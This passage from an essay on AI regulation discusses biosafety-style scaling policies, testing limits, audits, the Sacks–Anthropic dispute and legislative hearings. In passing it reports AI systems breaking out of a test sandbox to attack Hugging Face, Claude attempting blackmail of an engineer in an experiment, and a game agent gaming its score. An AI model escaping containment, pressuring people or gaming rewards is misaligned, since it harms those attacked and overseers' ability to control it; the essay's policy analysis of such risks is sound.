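LawAI warns that the product frame can miss risks that arise during development. The Hugging Face break-in was one such case, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face either, since only individuals can claim under it. California's SB 53 comes closer to covering such risks because it regulates a process. It requires large developers to publish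 how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

### Levels borrowed from laboratories

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, is a clear example of a rule modelled on the handling of organisms. It set out AI Safety Levels, which the company said were loosely based on the biosafety levels used in US laboratories. Scientists can work with harmless bacteria on an open bench at biosafety level 1, while at level 4 they handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed laboratories, often wearing suits with their own air supply. Anthropic likewise planned to require stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and it has revised the policy several times since.

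Comparing AI models to pathogens leads to different conclusions than comparing them to garden plants. A microbiologist who can't predict how a sample will behave locks it away until she knows more, rather than waiting to see what happens as a gardener would with a plant. Pathogens also resemble models in a way that plants mostly don't, because a thief who gets one vial, or one copy of the weights, can make as many more as he likes.

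The analogy is weaker on how anyone assigns the level. Laboratories know from past outbreaks how infectious Ebola is and how many people it kills, but a developer has to make a new model before anyone can find out how dangerous it is. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore called for tests during training each time the effective computation had grown fourfold. If a model proved more dangerous than the company's safeguards allowed for, the company was supposed to stop until it had better ones.

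Anthropic said explicitly that it modeled its policy on biosafety. It is plausible, but not established, that biosafety also influenced legislation through such policies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, possibly in several tiers, and companies such as Anthropic already had such frameworks. But legislators could have taken the idea of stricter rules for greater dangers from the regulation of explosives or nuclear fuel, and the statute doesn't classify models as if they were pathogens.

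### Tests, audits and proofs

Rules that rely on testing don't require anyone to understand the weights. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and to reduce the risks they find. Testing fits the literal meaning of "grown", because a grown model has no design to certify. It also fits "engineered", because car makers crash-test cars even though they designed every part.

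A model that passes every test can still fail many times in use. If it passes n independent tests without a fault, a statistical rule of thumb puts the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with that result at about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could be one in a thousand, so a model that answers a million similar requests a day could fail a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which would have been false for the hundred copies of BERT.

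Audits add an outsider who checks whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who called the laws passed in New York, California and Illinois a good first step but thought that third-party audits combined with legal liability were also necessary. The combination makes sense, and neither the auditor nor the court needs a theory of how the weights came about. Before anyone gets hurt, an auditor can catch a company that skips a test, while the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to look for dangers that aren't on the auditor's list.

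Some researchers want developers to prove that a system is safe before using it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed combining a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, a precise statement of what it must never do, and a checker that proves it will comply. Engineers already prove things of this kind about narrow systems. For example, they can prove that a lift's doors won't open between floors, because they can define "open" and "between floors" precisely. Nobody can yet define what it means for a chatbot never to mislead anyone, and the reliability of any proof also depends on how accurately its model describes the world.

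A law that demanded such a proof for the whole of a large neural network would, for now, amount to a ban, which Yudkowsky and Soares might welcome. A less drastic law could allow a grown model but require proofs about the programs it writes. An opaque model can write a control program along with a proof that the program is safe, and a small, conventionally built checker can verify the proof without anyone inspecting the model's weights.

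People also argue about these choices by comparing AI oversight to existing regulators. The Rockefeller Foundation points out that "an FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, implies government inspection before release, while "an MPAA for AI", after the film industry's own ratings body, implies self-regulation. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) covers a sarcastic comparison by Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, to the office where Americans apply for a driving licence. Sacks was presumably thinking of the DMV's queues, but his comparison describes testing rather well, because a driving examiner passes or fails someone by watching how she drives, without knowing anything about how her brain works.

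### The creature and the charge of fear-mongering

Sacks and Anthropic had been arguing since the previous autumn, when the growth metaphor featured in a public row about regulation. On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) recalls being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He later calls AI "more akin to something grown than something made".

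"Creature" claims more than "grown". A plant is alive, but people don't fear that it will move around on its own. The essay's best evidence, however, is a computer program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game, which Clark and Amodei described in 2016. The program drove its boat in circles, hitting the same targets for points and catching fire, and never finished the race, because the score was a poor measure of winning.

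Clark's demands are much milder than his imagery. He wants the public to force companies to share economic data, monitor effects on mental health and publish details about misaligned systems. In a note added after the talk, he says that his policy ideas don't depend on whether AI is really self-aware. It is enough that something complicated is happening inside these systems that nobody can fully explain or predict. By his own account, then, his case for the policies doesn't need the image of AI as a creature, which adds fear.

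Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, replied the next day, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, in this case by getting rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

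The two sides had been fighting over state laws for months. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), the White House had supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Anthropic called "too blunt". After Congress failed to pass the ban, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a major bill in California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, two weeks before Clark published his essay, so the essay can't have helped to pass it. SB 53 also applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which weakens the charge that it crushes startups. Sacks also had a wider worry that each of the fifty states might write its own rules, which doesn't depend on any single law.

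*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Clark's line about growing systems and calls the dispute a real philosophical divide over the nature of the technology. Albergotti thinks Clark and Amodei are sincere. They may be, but sincere people can also be self-interested, and Axios raised the question of hypocrisy about both sides. The disagreement over what AI is also doesn't explain the disagreement over policy. Sacks could accept that nobody wrote the weights and still oppose state laws, and Clark could support the same disclosure rules even if engineers had designed every circuit.

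Anthropic used different language when it addressed Washington. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told a House committee in June that the United States could win "the race to build powerful AI". *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), published a week after Sacks's attack, refers to "making products that are genuinely useful". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The creature metaphor gave Sacks an easy target, but he was attacking a position on regulation that Anthropic had taken before the metaphor appeared.

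### What legislators heard

Clark testified in June 2025 at a hearing about competition with China. Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* recounts that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". Representative Neal Dunn asked about an experiment in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Representative Nathaniel Moran came close to the growth metaphor when he said that the system "effectively writes the rules". He seems to have had in mind the same distinction that appears in recital 12.

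Most of the questions were about losing control. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems and leave everyone to deal with the result. Representative Dusty Johnson thought the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Films and experiments had evidently affected legislators, though even those who are frightened may disagree about what to do.

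On January 8, 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a House of Lords debate on whether advanced AI would remain controllable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He prepared his speech with the help of the campaign group ControlAI. He relied on a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might "evade human oversight and control". A warning from the head of a security service carries weight with legislators regardless of what they believe about how AI is trained.

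Opinion among Trump's officials may have shifted too. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* cites Vice President JD Vance's earlier dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" and reports that it was "then common" in the administration to believe that people overstated AI's capabilities.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Maria Cantwell told a hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee that one of OpenAI's models "broke out of the sandbox". She then asked Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, about the need for a strong federal testing programme. Sinha would object to the sandbox metaphor. But Cantwell could cite an actual attack on a specific company, so her case for testing would hold whether OpenAI had built the model or grown it.
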